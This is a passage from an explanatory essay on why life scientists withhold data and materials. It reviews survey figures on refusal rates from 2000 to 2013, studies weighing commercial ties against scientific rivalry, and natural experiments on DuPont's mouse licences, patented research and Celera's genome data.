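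Some scientists also told Campbell's group that they had responded to a refusal by delaying or denying requests from the person or laboratory that refused them. If that is common, a single refusal for commercial reasons may lead to several more between people who have no commercial interest. A survey that measures the effects of commerce by comparing scientists with and without company ties would miss those later refusals.

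### How a 10% refusal rate can affect 47% of geneticists

The figures of 47% and 10% differ because the first is the share of geneticists who had a request refused, while the second is the share of all requests that were refused.

Suppose that each request has a 10% chance of refusal, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that one request succeeds is 0.9, and the chance that six in a row succeed is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The chance of at least one refusal in six requests is therefore

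1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

So the two headline figures are compatible. A person who asks often enough will eventually meet a refusal even in a generous field.

The example is simplified. HealthDay puts the real average at about nine requests per geneticist, and the same calculation then predicts that 61% would meet a refusal. The true figure was lower, probably in part because some scientists ask more often than others. If three-quarters of geneticists made four requests each and the other quarter made 24, the average would still be nine, but only about 49% would meet a refusal. Those who ask often are refused several times but counted only once. Refusals may also cluster, as when someone writes three times to the same unhelpful laboratory.

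It is harder to explain why 47% had met a refusal when only 12% admitted making one. Scientists in the survey had received an average of 19.4 requests each over the three years. If they refused one request in ten, that averages about two refusals per scientist, and the 12% would each have had to turn down about 16 requests to account for them all. The estimate is rough because it applies the refusal rate for geneticists' requests to everyone in the survey. A few laboratories with a much-wanted mouse or cell line might have refused that often, but it seems likelier that some people forgot their refusals or did not want to admit them. Others may have left letters unanswered without realizing that the senders would probably count this as a refusal.

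### Several papers from one survey

The survey of 2000 produced at least three sets of figures, which writers sometimes cite as if they came from separate studies. The JAMA paper reported the 47% and the 12%. The American Scientist article reported that roughly 30% of geneticists had withheld results before publication. *Data withholding in genetics and the other life sciences* (2006), led by Blumenthal, found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld something in at least one of 13 ways. The percentages differ because they measure different conduct. They can't confirm one another, since a sample with too many secretive scientists would raise all of them.

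The papers describe the respondents differently. The American Scientist paper refers to 1,820 members of genetics departments, which is nearly everyone who replied to the survey, but the JAMA paper counted only 1,240 as geneticists. The larger group probably includes many people who did not think of themselves as geneticists.

The 2006 paper defines withholding most broadly. Its questions covered casual conversations, seminars and conferences as well as written papers, according to Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed*. Scientists reported whether they had avoided disclosing unpublished information in conversation, or had kept information out of a manuscript to protect their scientific lead or its commercial value. Among geneticists, 35% had withheld something when publishing and 23% in conversation, compared with 25% and 12% of other life scientists. At least 14% of geneticists must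 have done both, since those figures add up to 58% and only 44% had withheld anything. By this definition, Heyneker's talk without the DNA sequence would have counted as withholding if he had worked at a university.

Scientists were more likely to withhold in at least one of the paper's analyses if they were male, had relationships with industry, had had mentors who discouraged sharing, had had a bad experience with sharing, or had received formal instruction in how to share data. The paper examined two kinds of withholding in two groups of scientists, and a factor that mattered in one analysis did not necessarily matter in the others. The finding about formal instruction complicates the case for using training courses to reduce withholding. Courses may teach young scientists about patents and agreements they would otherwise have ignored, or may make them better at recognising their own withholding.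 The researchers said only that the effects of formal training were not straightforward.

HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding, such as consulting for a company or owning shares in it, as one would expect from Kenney's argument about professors with shares.

The article in American Scientist suggests that commercial ties had only a small effect on secrecy, at least at conferences. Among geneticists with no industry relationships, 12% said they usually or always held back unpublished information at professional meetings, compared with 15% of those with company support for their work and 19% of those who stood to profit personally.

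Scientists' reasons for withholding before publication were mostly academic. Of those who had withheld, 75% called it very important to protect their students' ability to publish, and 67% said the same of their own. Only 21% said it was very important to honour an agreement with a company. This comparison slightly understates the influence of sponsors, because scientists without a sponsor could not give that reason. Even so, the answers suggest that contracts were not the main cause.

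The fear of losing priority had some basis. Among geneticists who had shared results before publication, 35% reported that someone had then beaten them to a finding, including 40% of those with personal financial ties to industry and 28% of those with none. If scientists with such ties work on more competitive problems, they have an academic reason to be more guarded, and a comparison by industry ties alone will attribute some of that caution to money. Later surveys by Hong and Walsh, and by Walsh, Cho and Cohen, also measured competition.

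Sharing early also benefited many of the same people. More than half said it had led to collaborations and new publications, and 41% said it had let them do research that would otherwise have been impossible. Openness was risky but fairly likely to help, which may be why so many geneticists were open with some colleagues and guarded with others. They were most guarded with scientists in industry. Of those with any financial tie to a company, 31% usually or always withheld unpublished information from industrial scientists, compared with 16% of those without ties. A professor who consults for one firm may be unwilling, or contractually unable, to help its competitors.

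### Students and postdoctoral researchers in 2003

In 2003 Campbell's group surveyed 1,077 second-year doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences at 50 universities, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports that 23.0% of the life science trainees had been refused a request connected with published research, and 20.6% had been refused one connected with unpublished research. It also reports that 7.9% had themselves refused a request about their own published work.

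The trainees' 23% can't be compared directly with the geneticists' 47% because the two figures have different denominators. The 47% is a share of geneticists who had made a request, while the 23% is a share of all trainees, some of whom had probably never made one. Trainees had also had less time to be refused.

About half the trainees (533, or 50.8%) said that withholding had harmed the progress of their research, and a third said it had harmed their education. At most 467 had been refused a request related to published or unpublished work, so at least 66 reported harm to their research without having been refused themselves. Some of them may have been affected by refusals to an adviser or colleague, and some may have blamed secrecy for a project that was going badly for other reasons. Trainees who had been refused were significantly more likely to report harm to their education. The researchers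 judged the problem to be more serious in the life sciences than in the two comparison fields.

### The repeat survey of 2013

In early 2013 the group drew a new sample of 3,000 life scientists by the same method as in 2000 and mailed them many of the same questions. Comparing the two surveys is the closest the series comes to measuring change. The proportions of scientists who had refused a request, or had their own request refused, did not differ significantly from those in 2000.

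In 2013, scientists reported receiving an average of 10.8 requests in three years, down from 19.4, and making 6.6, down from 8.4. They also made an average of 8.4 requests to third-party repositories, which store data or materials and supply them to anyone who qualifies. A biologist who once had to write to a colleague for a plasmid could by then often order it from a collection, without depending on the colleague's willingness to share. Scientists were also less likely than before to say that sharing had led to new research or collaborations, perhaps because repository staff do not ask about a scientist's work or suggest a joint paper.

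A stable share of scientists meeting refusals is slightly less reassuring than it looks. As in the worked example, people who make fewer requests should meet fewer refusals, so if just as many still met one, each request may have become somewhat more likely to fail. That could happen without anyone becoming more secretive, if repositories took over the easy requests and left colleagues with the difficult or contested ones.

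The group gave reasons to think that deliberate policy had helped. In *Codifying Collegiality*, Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014) asked the same 2013 respondents what had influenced their sharing, and 65% said that NIH policies had encouraged it. Since 2003 the NIH had required a data-sharing plan with large grant applications. Of the scientists whom journals required to deposit data with a third party, 90% said they always did, as did 83% of those required to deposit biological materials. These compliance figures are self-reported, and Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that scientists who broke the rules were seldom penalized.

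Twenty per cent of respondents said that their institutions' material transfer agreements had discouraged them from sharing, and 25% said the same of other technology transfer policies. Pham-Kanter and colleagues thought that industry relationships had a somewhat stronger negative effect than recent research had found. However, about a third of scientists ignored the requirements of material transfer agreements, so strict agreements may restrict sharing less than universities intend.

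The 2013 response rate was also much lower, at 41% compared with 64% in 2000. If scientists who refuse requests were less likely to answer a questionnaire about sharing, their absence could have hidden a rise in refusals. The surveys are too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction.

### Change over time and the scientists the surveys left out

Steven Rosenberg, the chief of surgery at the National Cancer Institute, told HealthDay in 2002 that the secrecy companies imposed on scientists they funded had worsened in recent years. He may have been right, but the faculty surveys are not enough to tell. About 9% of respondents in a 1994–95 survey of life scientists across fields admitted refusing to share research results in general, and 12% of geneticists surveyed in 2000 admitted refusing a request concerning published work. The difference is too small, and the questions and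 groups too dissimilar, to establish a trend. None of the surveys covers the period before 1984, eight years after Genentech was founded.

The biggest gap is that none of the faculty surveys sampled scientists employed by firms. They all sampled people at the universities with the most research money. The two company surveys asked about firms' dealings with universities, so they could not show how often a company's own biologists withheld a sequence or refused to send a cell line. The questions about refused requests in 2000 and 2013 concerned exchanges between academics, so professors were not supposed to count refusals by companies.

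Blumenthal and Campbell's surveys could understate how much secrecy rose. Suppose a biologist who used to answer every letter left a university for a company in 1980 and could no longer send anything out. Other scientists would have lost access to her materials because of commerce, but she would no longer have been in the population surveyed. If the biologists who remained at the university kept sharing as before, the percentages would not have changed.

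## Surveys that tested whether money or scientific rivalry was the cause

The Boston surveys began too late to show how guarded biologists had been before companies entered the field. In 1998 the sociologist John Walsh and his colleagues asked a new sample of scientists two of Hagstrom's 1966 questions, slightly reworded. Hong and Walsh compared the two sets of answers, then used the 1998 answers to test whether commercial ties or the fear of losing priority better predicted secrecy.

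### Secrecy and fear of rivals in 1966 and 1998

Hagstrom asked scientists whether they felt safe discussing their current research with all others doing similar work at other institutions, with most of them, or only with a few they trusted. Hong and Walsh counted everyone who did not choose "all" as at least somewhat secretive. This puts a biologist who would talk to every colleague except one rival in the same group as a biologist who talks to almost nobody.

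The other question was how concerned scientists were about being anticipated, meaning that someone else publishes their discovery first. Hagstrom's own paper on his survey, *Competition in Science* (1974), reports that more than 60% of scientists had been anticipated at least once in their careers.

| Field | Did not feel safe with everyone, 1966 | 1998 | At least slightly concerned about being anticipated, 1966 | 1998 |
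|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 55% | 87% | 63% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Physics | 48% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| All three | 49% | 72% | 64% | 74% |

The combined rise in secrecy from 49% to 72% is slightly overstated, because biologists made up 30% of the scientists who answered that question in 1966 and 46% in 1998. With the 1966 mix of fields, the 1998 figure would be about 69%.

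Secrecy also rose in mathematics and physics, where fewer scientists had anything to sell, so commercial biotechnology cannot be the whole explanation. Growing fear of rivals does not fully explain the rise either. The share of physicists who were guarded about their work rose by 16 percentage points between 1966 and 1998, even though physicists were no more worried that someone else would publish their results first.

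In biology the share rose by 32 points, and Hong and Walsh found that the difference between biology and the other two fields was unlikely to be due to chance. The extra rise could be due to commerce, since biology was the field that the new companies had entered, or to scientific rivalry, since the fear of being anticipated also grew much more in biology than elsewhere.

Changes to the questionnaire may explain some of the increase. The 1998 version excluded scientists' collaborators, who are probably the people they felt safest with, and no longer limited the question to people at other institutions. These changes could have pushed the answers up or down, but they applied to all three fields, so they are less likely to explain why biology changed most.

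The samples also differed. Hagstrom got replies from 89% of the scientists he approached, while the 1998 survey got replies from 51.3%. The 1998 survey drew its biologists from the membership lists of biochemistry, molecular biology and cell biology societies. Hagstrom drew his from universities with graduate programmes and may have reached more people in other specialities. Hong and Walsh partly checked for this by replacing Hagstrom's biologists with a 1968 survey of 387 medical researchers at two hospitals, and they got very similar results. Only 89 biologists answered the question on secrecy in 1998, but the margin of error is still only about seven points, far less than the rise.

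Two surveys 32 years apart also can't show when biologists became more guarded. The change might have come by 1975, before Genentech existed, or mostly in the 1990s.

### What predicted secrecy in 1998

Hong and Walsh next ran a regression on the 1998 replies. The regression estimated how strongly each factor was associated with secrecy among scientists who were alike in the other measured respects, which included field, sex, years since the doctorate, number of publications and type of university. They reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is how many times larger or smaller those odds become.

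For fear of being anticipated the odds ratio was 2.2 for each step on a four-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned". Suppose a scientist who is slightly concerned has a 70% chance of being guarded. The odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. For a similar scientist who is moderately concerned, one step up, the odds are 2.33 × 2.2, or about 5.13, which corresponds to a probability of

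5.13 ÷ (1 + 5.13) ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

Industry funding had an odds ratio of 6.4, which would raise the same 70% to about 94%. Having a collaborator in industry had an odds ratio of 0.2, which would lower the 70% to about 32%, but this result was statistically weaker (p below 0.10, where researchers usually require 0.05). Having applied for a patent made no clear difference.

The odds ratios for funding (6.4) and competition (2.2) cannot be compared directly to judge how much more money mattered than rivalry. The ratio for funding compares scientists who had it with scientists who did not, while the ratio for competition covers only one step of the scale. Over all three steps, from no concern to great concern, the odds rise by a factor of 2.2³, or almost 11.

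The funding result is also fragile. Only about 5% of the 202 scientists in the sample, roughly ten people, had industry funding, and the regression used only the 143 scientists who had answered every relevant question. Given the published standard error, the data are compatible with a true ratio between about 1.2 and 36. When Hong and Walsh estimated the missing answers to include all 202 scientists, the ratio for funding fell to about 2.2 and was no longer statistically significant. The ratio for competition hardly changed.

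Among the 64 biologists with complete answers, each one-step increase in concern about rivals multiplied the odds of secrecy by about 4.5, and funding again had no statistically significant effect. Funding did have a significant effect among physicists and mathematicians, with an odds ratio of about 48. But none of the mathematicians had industry funding, so that estimate depends on about four physicists.

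In 1998 only 7% of the biologists had industry funding, which limits how much of their secrecy it could have caused directly. Even if the funding made every one of them guarded, it would account for only 7 percentage points of the 87% who were guarded. Other commercial ties could have contributed more. Thirty per cent of the biologists had applied for a patent in the previous five years, and the survey did not cover shares or start-up companies.

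Hong and Walsh suggest that industry collaboration is associated with less secrecy, and industry funding with more, because companies want different things from the two arrangements. A company that collaborates with a professor learns what the professor hears from the rest of the field, so it has reason to tolerate open conversation. A company that only provides funding may be using the laboratory as a subcontractor on its own project. The explanation is plausible, but only about a dozen scientists in the sample had a collaborator in industry.

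The competition result has a different weakness. The same person reported both the fear and the secrecy, and the two questions are close in meaning. A scientist who worries about being anticipated almost by definition has a reason not to feel safe. A suspicious person could give both answers even in a field with few rivals.

### Requests for materials in 2003 and 2004

Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2007), in *Where Excludability Matters*, measured competition by asking biologists how many laboratories were competing with theirs to publish first, a measure that depends less on temperament. In autumn 2004 they mailed a questionnaire to 1,125 researchers in universities, hospitals, government laboratories and non-profit institutes, and 414 replied, a response rate of 40%.

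About three-quarters of the respondents had requested research materials or data in the previous two years, and 19% of the most recent requests had gone unmet. Each year, unmet requests to other academics led to roughly one abandoned project for every ten researchers. Among genomics researchers, 18% of requests went unmet, compared with a 10% refusal rate in 2000. Walsh and colleagues took this as a sign that the problem was growing, but the Boston group's repeat survey in 2013 found no significant change.

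The survey also gives some idea of how company scientists behaved, which the Boston surveys could not. Academics reported that 33% of their requests to industry went unmet, compared with 18% of their requests to other academics. They also reported leaving 31% of industry's requests unmet, but only 6% of requests from other academics. Much of the difficulty therefore arose when materials had to pass between a university and a company.

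Each additional competing laboratory lowered the odds that a request for material would succeed by about 6%. The odds of obtaining a drug were about one-ninth of those for other materials. Whether the material had a patent made no clear difference.

Among scientists who received requests, each additional competing laboratory was associated with about 8% more refusals. Laboratories that received many requests relative to their budget also refused more, as one would expect if scientists sometimes refused to avoid the extra work.

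Scientists with a history of business activity, such as licensing an invention or starting a company, also refused more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain. A working-paper version of the study reports a difference of only 1%. The standard error is implausibly small for a yes-or-no variable among 202 people, which suggests that the analysis coded "yes" as 100 instead of 1. If so, business-active scientists refused almost three times as many requests as other scientists, about the same difference as 13 extra competing laboratories made. Commerce would then have mattered a good deal for sharing materials.

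Some scientists withheld results as well as materials for commercial reasons. Cohen and Walsh report from the same survey that 7% had delayed a publication by more than a month at least once in two years to protect its commercial value. In answer to another question, 4% said they had decided at least once not to publish a result for that reason.

### Why ignoring a letter is easier than enforcing a patent

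Only about 1% of the academics had to delay or change a project because of someone else's patent, and none abandoned one. Cohen and Walsh explain why patents caused less trouble than materials by comparing how hard it is for a scientist to shut others out with what the scientist gains by it.

A scientist who wants to enforce a patent must first discover that another laboratory is using the invention, which is hard while the work is unpublished. A warning letter may have no effect. A lawsuit is expensive, could end with the court cancelling the patent, and would probably win only a small payment for an experiment that is already over. Most academics also don't know whether they are infringing a patent, as only 5% regularly checked for patents related to their research.

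A researcher who wants a plasmid or a cell line has to ask its owner for it. The owner can refuse by not replying, whereas agreeing takes work and may help a competitor, so even a slight worry about priority or money may be enough to prevent a reply. Owners may also forget the requests they ignored, which may explain why academics reported leaving only 6% of colleagues' requests unmet, while the people asking put the figure at 18%.

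Patent owners sometimes gain by letting others infringe. The biotechnology company Human Genome Sciences held a patent on a receptor, a protein on the cell surface that receives signals. NIH scientists used the receptor without a licence and discovered its role in HIV infection. The company welcomed their research, which had made its patent more valuable.

The account applies equally to scientists with no commercial motive. Cohen and Walsh cite Chinese scientists who became reluctant to share avian influenza samples after foreign researchers, in their view, failed to credit them properly. The dispute over credit restricted other countries' access to samples they needed to study a dangerous virus.

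The account can help explain why scientists withhold materials more often than they assert patents. Its main problem is that it predicts more refusals than the surveys find. Ignoring a letter takes almost no effort and answering it takes work, yet academics grant about four-fifths of requests. Cohen and Walsh suggest that scientists expect favours in return and that a norm of sharing still influences them, but they acknowledge that they have no direct statistical evidence of how strong the norm is.

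### University transfer offices and their contracts

Lei, Juneja and Wright (2009), in *Patents versus patenting*, object to the finding that patents rarely interfere with research. They argue that patents do their harm indirectly. A university that hopes to profit from inventions tells its scientists not to send out any materials without a material transfer agreement, and the agreement causes delays whether or not a patent exists. If they are right, a survey that separates patents from problems with materials hides one of the main effects of commerce.

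In 2005 Lei and colleagues wrote to all faculty in departments related to agricultural biology at four universities and received 85 usable replies. More than half said getting other people's research tools had become harder over the previous five years. Only 6% thought scientific competition had increased in that time, while 45% said obtaining tools from other academics now involved more material transfer agreements. A typical agreement with another university took four months, and one with a company took six.

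The researchers also interviewed 11 of the scientists about 17 cases of difficulty. Only one involved an academic competitor who withheld something. At least ten apparently arose only because universities and governments were protecting their own financial interests.

Walsh and colleagues found less trouble with these contracts. Only 42% of requests led to a demand for an agreement, and about 11% to negotiations of more than a month. Requests that produced an agreement were more likely to succeed, presumably because a scientist who means to ignore a request does not send a contract. Both surveys can be right, since one mainly measured whether the material arrived and the other how long it took. Lei and colleagues add that a survey covering only two years will miss some long negotiations, and may count them as refusals if the material has not yet arrived.

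Walsh and colleagues reported that 30% of agreements restricted publication of the results. In 38%, the supplier asked for reach-through rights, which are claims on whatever the recipient later invents with the material. Companies asked for each of these terms more often than universities did, but 29% of agreements between academic institutions also asked for reach-through rights.

Lei and colleagues make a good case that transfer offices slow exchanges, but their case against competition as a cause is weaker. Only a quarter of the scientists they wrote to replied, and the survey asked for opinions about a five-year period, long after most of the growth in university patenting had begun. Competition might have been intense throughout those years without increasing. Scientists may also be quicker to blame an administrator who sends a contract than a colleague who goes silent without explanation.

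As in the 2013 survey, many scientists disobeyed the offices. Agreements covered only 21% of the cases in which the agricultural biologists had supplied tools to other academics. Later interviews with Australian synthetic biologists, who redesign organisms for new purposes, found that some ignored or bypassed university commercialization offices. In *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, one scientist recalls that the university's office wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process. A survey of scientists' own motives can still miss restrictions that come from their employer.

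### Why competition and commerce are hard to separate

The samples in these studies are small. Jerry Thursby and his colleagues published a larger survey in 2018, covering 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. Bailey's *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* quotes their finding that in all but two fields, most scientists disclosed results before publication. Scientists varied in how often and why they disclosed results, and in whether they withheld crucial ones from public presentations, as Heyneker had done with the DNA sequence. A survey of that size can measure these differences precisely, but a single survey still can't easily show what causes them, which is also the main problem with the smaller studies.

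Important discoveries also tend to attract both scientific competition and commercial interest. Walsh and colleagues separately surveyed 93 academics who worked on three proteins of scientific and commercial interest. Among those who studied NF-κB, a protein that helps to control the immune system, 39% had industry funding and 32% had failed to get the last material they asked for. In the main sample, both figures were 19%. The NF-κB group had only about 35 people, so its figures are rough, and even exact ones would not show whether scientists refused requests in order to protect a product or a paper.

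Controlling for competition in a regression can understate the effect of money if commerce causes competition. Suppose a drug company begins funding work on a protein and ten more laboratories take it up. Scientists who used to share now worry about being scooped and stop answering letters. If the regression includes the number of competing laboratories, their silence will be counted as an effect of rivalry, even though it would not have occurred without the company's money. Leaving competition out creates the opposite problem, because caution that came from rivalry may then be counted as an effect of money.

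The desire for money and the desire for scientific credit occasionally conflict, which makes it easier to tell which one a scientist acted on. Philip Leder of Harvard, whose work had support from the chemical company DuPont as well as the NIH, delayed publishing his work on a mouse engineered to develop cancer while he applied for a patent. Two other scientists published similar work four months before he did. Cohen and Walsh note that by delaying, Leder lost scientific priority but secured patent priority for Harvard and DuPont. If he had cared only about credit, he would have published sooner.

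Public funding may also have contributed to secrecy, which neither side of the argument takes into account. Cohen and Walsh point out that larger NIH grants could make scientists more secretive, because a laboratory that keeps a unique material to itself may look uniquely qualified for the next grant. NIH funding grew rapidly in the same decades as biotechnology, so competition for government grants might have caused part of the rise in secrecy that appears to be commercial. But the NIH also required the scientists it funded to share, and nobody has measured the net effect.

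Rivalry and commerce probably mattered to different degrees for different forms of secrecy. The evidence favors rivalry as the cause of silence about unfinished work, because its association with secrecy survived the checks that weakened the association with industry funding, and because most guarded biologists had no industry funding. Commerce has more support as a cause of delayed papers. Hong and Walsh report that scientists in the 1994–95 survey who had delayed publication by more than six months most often cited patents as the reason, followed closely by priority. Scientists in that survey who refused to share results most often cited priority. Refusals to share materials seem to have involved rivalry, business interests and the effort of sending the materials.

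These surveys do not show what share of the rise in secrecy commerce caused. In The Scientist's *Tying Up Science*, Walsh blamed restricted access to materials on "a combination of scientific competition, wanting to publish first, and commercial interests more broadly".

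## Publication and citation records: what restricted access did to later research

Surveys can record that a biologist failed to get a mouse, but not which experiments other laboratories would have tried if the mouse had been easy to get. Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, reviews interviews in which patent attorneys at biotechnology companies said they looked at existing patents before deciding which projects to pursue, and that too many patents could be a "show stopper". A survey of delayed and abandoned work misses projects rejected at that stage, which is one reason for caution about the finding that patents seldom stop academic projects.

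From about 2005 economists tried counting papers instead. If restricted access to a discovery deters later research, fewer papers should build on it and cite it. But comparing restricted discoveries with freely available ones would be misleading, because people take the most trouble to protect what looks valuable, and valuable discoveries attract more citations anyway.

The ideal test would randomly assign new mice or genes to open or restricted access, but nobody has run such an experiment. Economists instead looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes access to some results but not to similar ones. The unaffected results show roughly what would have happened to the others without the event.

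### Engineered mice before and after 1998

One of these studies, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), examines the mouse that Leder engineered to develop cancer. DuPont held exclusive rights to Harvard's patent on the "Oncomouse" technique and also owned Cre-lox, a method its own scientists had invented for turning off a gene in one tissue or organ. According to the paper, the licence DuPont expected academics to sign required them to report their progress every year, limit informal exchanges of mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a share of revenue from any commercial product of the research. A laboratory could try to make its own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

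In July 1998 the NIH reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice, and a year later the two agreed to similar terms for Oncomice. The agreements let academic scientists use the mice without paying royalties or giving DuPont a claim on later inventions. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), scientists only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the cost of the mouse. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository in Maine, bred and distributed the animals.

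The agreements did not affect "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have deleted a chosen gene. The University of Utah had a patent on that technique but never enforced it, and researchers could already get the mice from the Jackson Laboratory for roughly what they cost to supply.

Murray and colleagues therefore had a treated group of 28 Cre-lox mice and 102 Oncomice, and a control group of 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 with spontaneous mutations. Each mouse first appeared in a paper published between 1987 and 1998. Biologists who use a mouse customarily cite that paper, so citations measure use better here than they usually do. The researchers counted citations up to 2006.

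Some invented figures show how the comparison works:

| Average citations per paper per year | Before the agreements | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated mice | 10 | 9.1 |
| Control mice | 20 | 14 |

At first sight the agreements seem to have done nothing, because citations to the treated papers fell. But citations to the control papers fell much further, to 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 of their earlier level. If the treated papers had followed the same course, they would have received 10 × 0.7 = 7 citations a year. They received 9.1, and

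9.1 ÷ 7 = 1.3, an increase of 30%.

Each group's later figure is compared with its own earlier one, so it does not matter that the control papers started with twice as many citations. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. Murray and colleagues made it with a statistical model that also adjusted for each paper's age and the calendar year. The model treated the first two years of each agreement separately because new experiments take time to be published. Their estimate was also 30%. The increase was 22% in the three years after those first two and 43% after that.

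Most of the new citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had cited it was too small to distinguish from chance. According to the American Economic Association's account, papers citing the treated mice also began to carry subject keywords that had never been linked to those mice. DuPont's terms had apparently kept out people with other uses for the mice more than they had slowed the laboratories already using them. Many of those people had probably never asked for a mouse, so a survey of refused requests would have missed them.

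The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same course without DuPont's agreements. Cre-lox gives scientists more control than a simple knock-out, so its popularity might have grown anyway. However, citation rates for the treated and knock-out papers were statistically indistinguishable before the agreements, and the result held when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in the treated group. Citations to Oncomice, an older technique, also rose by 27%.

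The 30% may still overstate the gain to biology as a whole. A laboratory that switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse would add a citation to one group and remove one from the other, without doing any more research.

Another argument is that scientists and companies have more reason to make a discovery if they expect to control it. The journal version of the study by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is some of the only evidence on the argument, which Cohen and Walsh had left open for lack of data. But it mainly concerns academics, who made new mice with existing techniques, so it doesn't show whether DuPont would have developed Cre-lox without the prospect of licence fees.

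### Papers whose findings later came under patent

In 1998 Eisenberg and another legal scholar, Michael Heller, warned of an "anticommons" in biomedicine, in which so many people own pieces of early research that nobody can afford to assemble the permissions for the next step. Murray and Stern (2005) observed in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* that the evidence was anecdotal, and tried to measure the effect.

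A study of all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 found a US patent on the same discovery for 169 of them. The patent was granted about three years after the article on average. Before 2001, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, so in the meantime a reader could often use the published finding without knowing that a patent was pending, and the owner could sue after the grant.

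Articles that would later have patents received 15% to 18% more citations than the others before the patent grant, but lost most of that lead afterward. Murray and Stern compared each article with its own earlier record, allowing for age and calendar year, and found that citations fell by just over 9% after the grant. In other versions of the analysis, the fall was as large as 17%. By the fourth year after the grant, citations were more than 25% below their earlier level, though the estimates for single years are imprecise.

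The fall in citations was clearest for articles with no company authors. Murray and Stern suggest that readers of a company's paper already expect a patent, so they learn nothing new when it is granted, whereas a patent on a university's research may surprise them.

A patent grant is a weaker natural experiment than the agreement with DuPont, because the authors or their employers had chosen to apply. They may have patented fashionable discoveries, whose citations would have faded sooner anyway. Murray and Stern tried to rule this out by comparing patented articles whose patents were granted early with those whose patents were granted late. Citations again fell by about 14% to 17%. They also asked a patent attorney to read 34 of the unpatented articles. The attorney judged 27 to be clearly patentable, which suggests that the patented and unpatented articles were similar in kind.

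Murray and Stern found no sign that patents on research tools did the most damage, though they should have if patents make it harder to get what an experiment requires.

They calculate that between one in eleven and one in six of the researchers who would have built on a patented discovery may have given up a project. The loss to science would be smaller if those researchers moved to equally good projects. Because the articles were in print all along, the study measures the effect of someone gaining the right to exclude others from published knowledge, not the effect of keeping knowledge out of print.

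### Celera's data and patents on genes

In the late 1990s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a company, Celera, were both sequencing the human genome. *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that they used different methods, so Celera sequenced some genes first and the public project sequenced others first. The public project's data were open to everyone. Celera controlled its own data through contracts that limited what users could do with them, until the public project sequenced the same genes and released the data, which took up to two years.

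Williams (2013) found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that genes first sequenced by Celera received 20% to 30% less later research and product development. The effect lasted after the data became public. A laboratory choosing a gene to study in 2001 would presumably have picked one with open data, and by the time Celera's data became public, it would have trained students and made materials for that gene. If so, even a short restriction imposed while researchers are deciding what to study could do lasting damage.

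The weak point is how each gene ended up in its group. If the public project had reached the genes that interested biologists most before Celera did, Celera's genes would have attracted less research whatever the access rules. Williams got similar results from a range of statistical models, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Six years later the same economist reported a very different result for patents. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) matched the exact gene sequences claimed in US patent applications, both successful and unsuccessful, with later research and commercial investment. Genes that were later patented had already looked more valuable, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have made patents seem to encourage research.

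Sampat and Williams used two natural experiments to separate the effect of gene patents from the value of the genes. One, which Ouellette (2015) singled out for praise in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, relied on differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and applicants cannot pick a lenient one, so one gene may be patented while an equally promising one is not. In both experiments, gene patents on average had no quantitatively important effect on later research or investment.

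Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) groups the Celera study with earlier work on patents, as evidence that intellectual property can reduce later innovation by 30% or more. This grouping obscures a difference in access, which makes the later result on gene patents look like a contradiction. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so a biologist who finds a gene's sequence in one can start work immediately, with or without permission. Anyone who wanted Celera's data had to accept the company's terms first.

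Eisenberg's explanation, which resembles the one Cohen and Walsh gave for plasmids and cell lines, is that a patent owner has to pursue users, while anyone who wants a database or a mouse has to approach its owner. Lawyers' fees and slow negotiations therefore discourage a patent owner from pursuing a poor laboratory, but they shut the same laboratory out of a restricted database. Scientists in Germany told interviewers that researchers infringed patents on research tools "behind locked laboratory doors", usually without the owner finding out, but researchers cannot use a sequence this way if they have never seen it.

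The mouse patents fit this explanation. Utah's patent on knock-out mice made little difference because the university ignored infringement and the mice were easy to get. DuPont's patents mattered because the company asserted them and limited transfers of the mice. But no one has compared the same genes under a patent and under a contract, so this explanation is only the most plausible reading of several separate studies.

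Sampat and Williams's finding is harder to reconcile with the fall of about 10% that Murray and Stern found. The difference could come from what the patents covered, since many articles in *Nature Biotechnology* describe methods and materials that are hard to reproduce without help. A university might also become stricter about sending materials once it has a patent to license, which is the indirect harm that Lei and colleagues had in mind. Or Murray and Stern's result might partly reflect which discoveries people chose to patent. The examiner comparison protects better against this problem and deserves more weight, at least for genes.

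### Public repositories as a remedy

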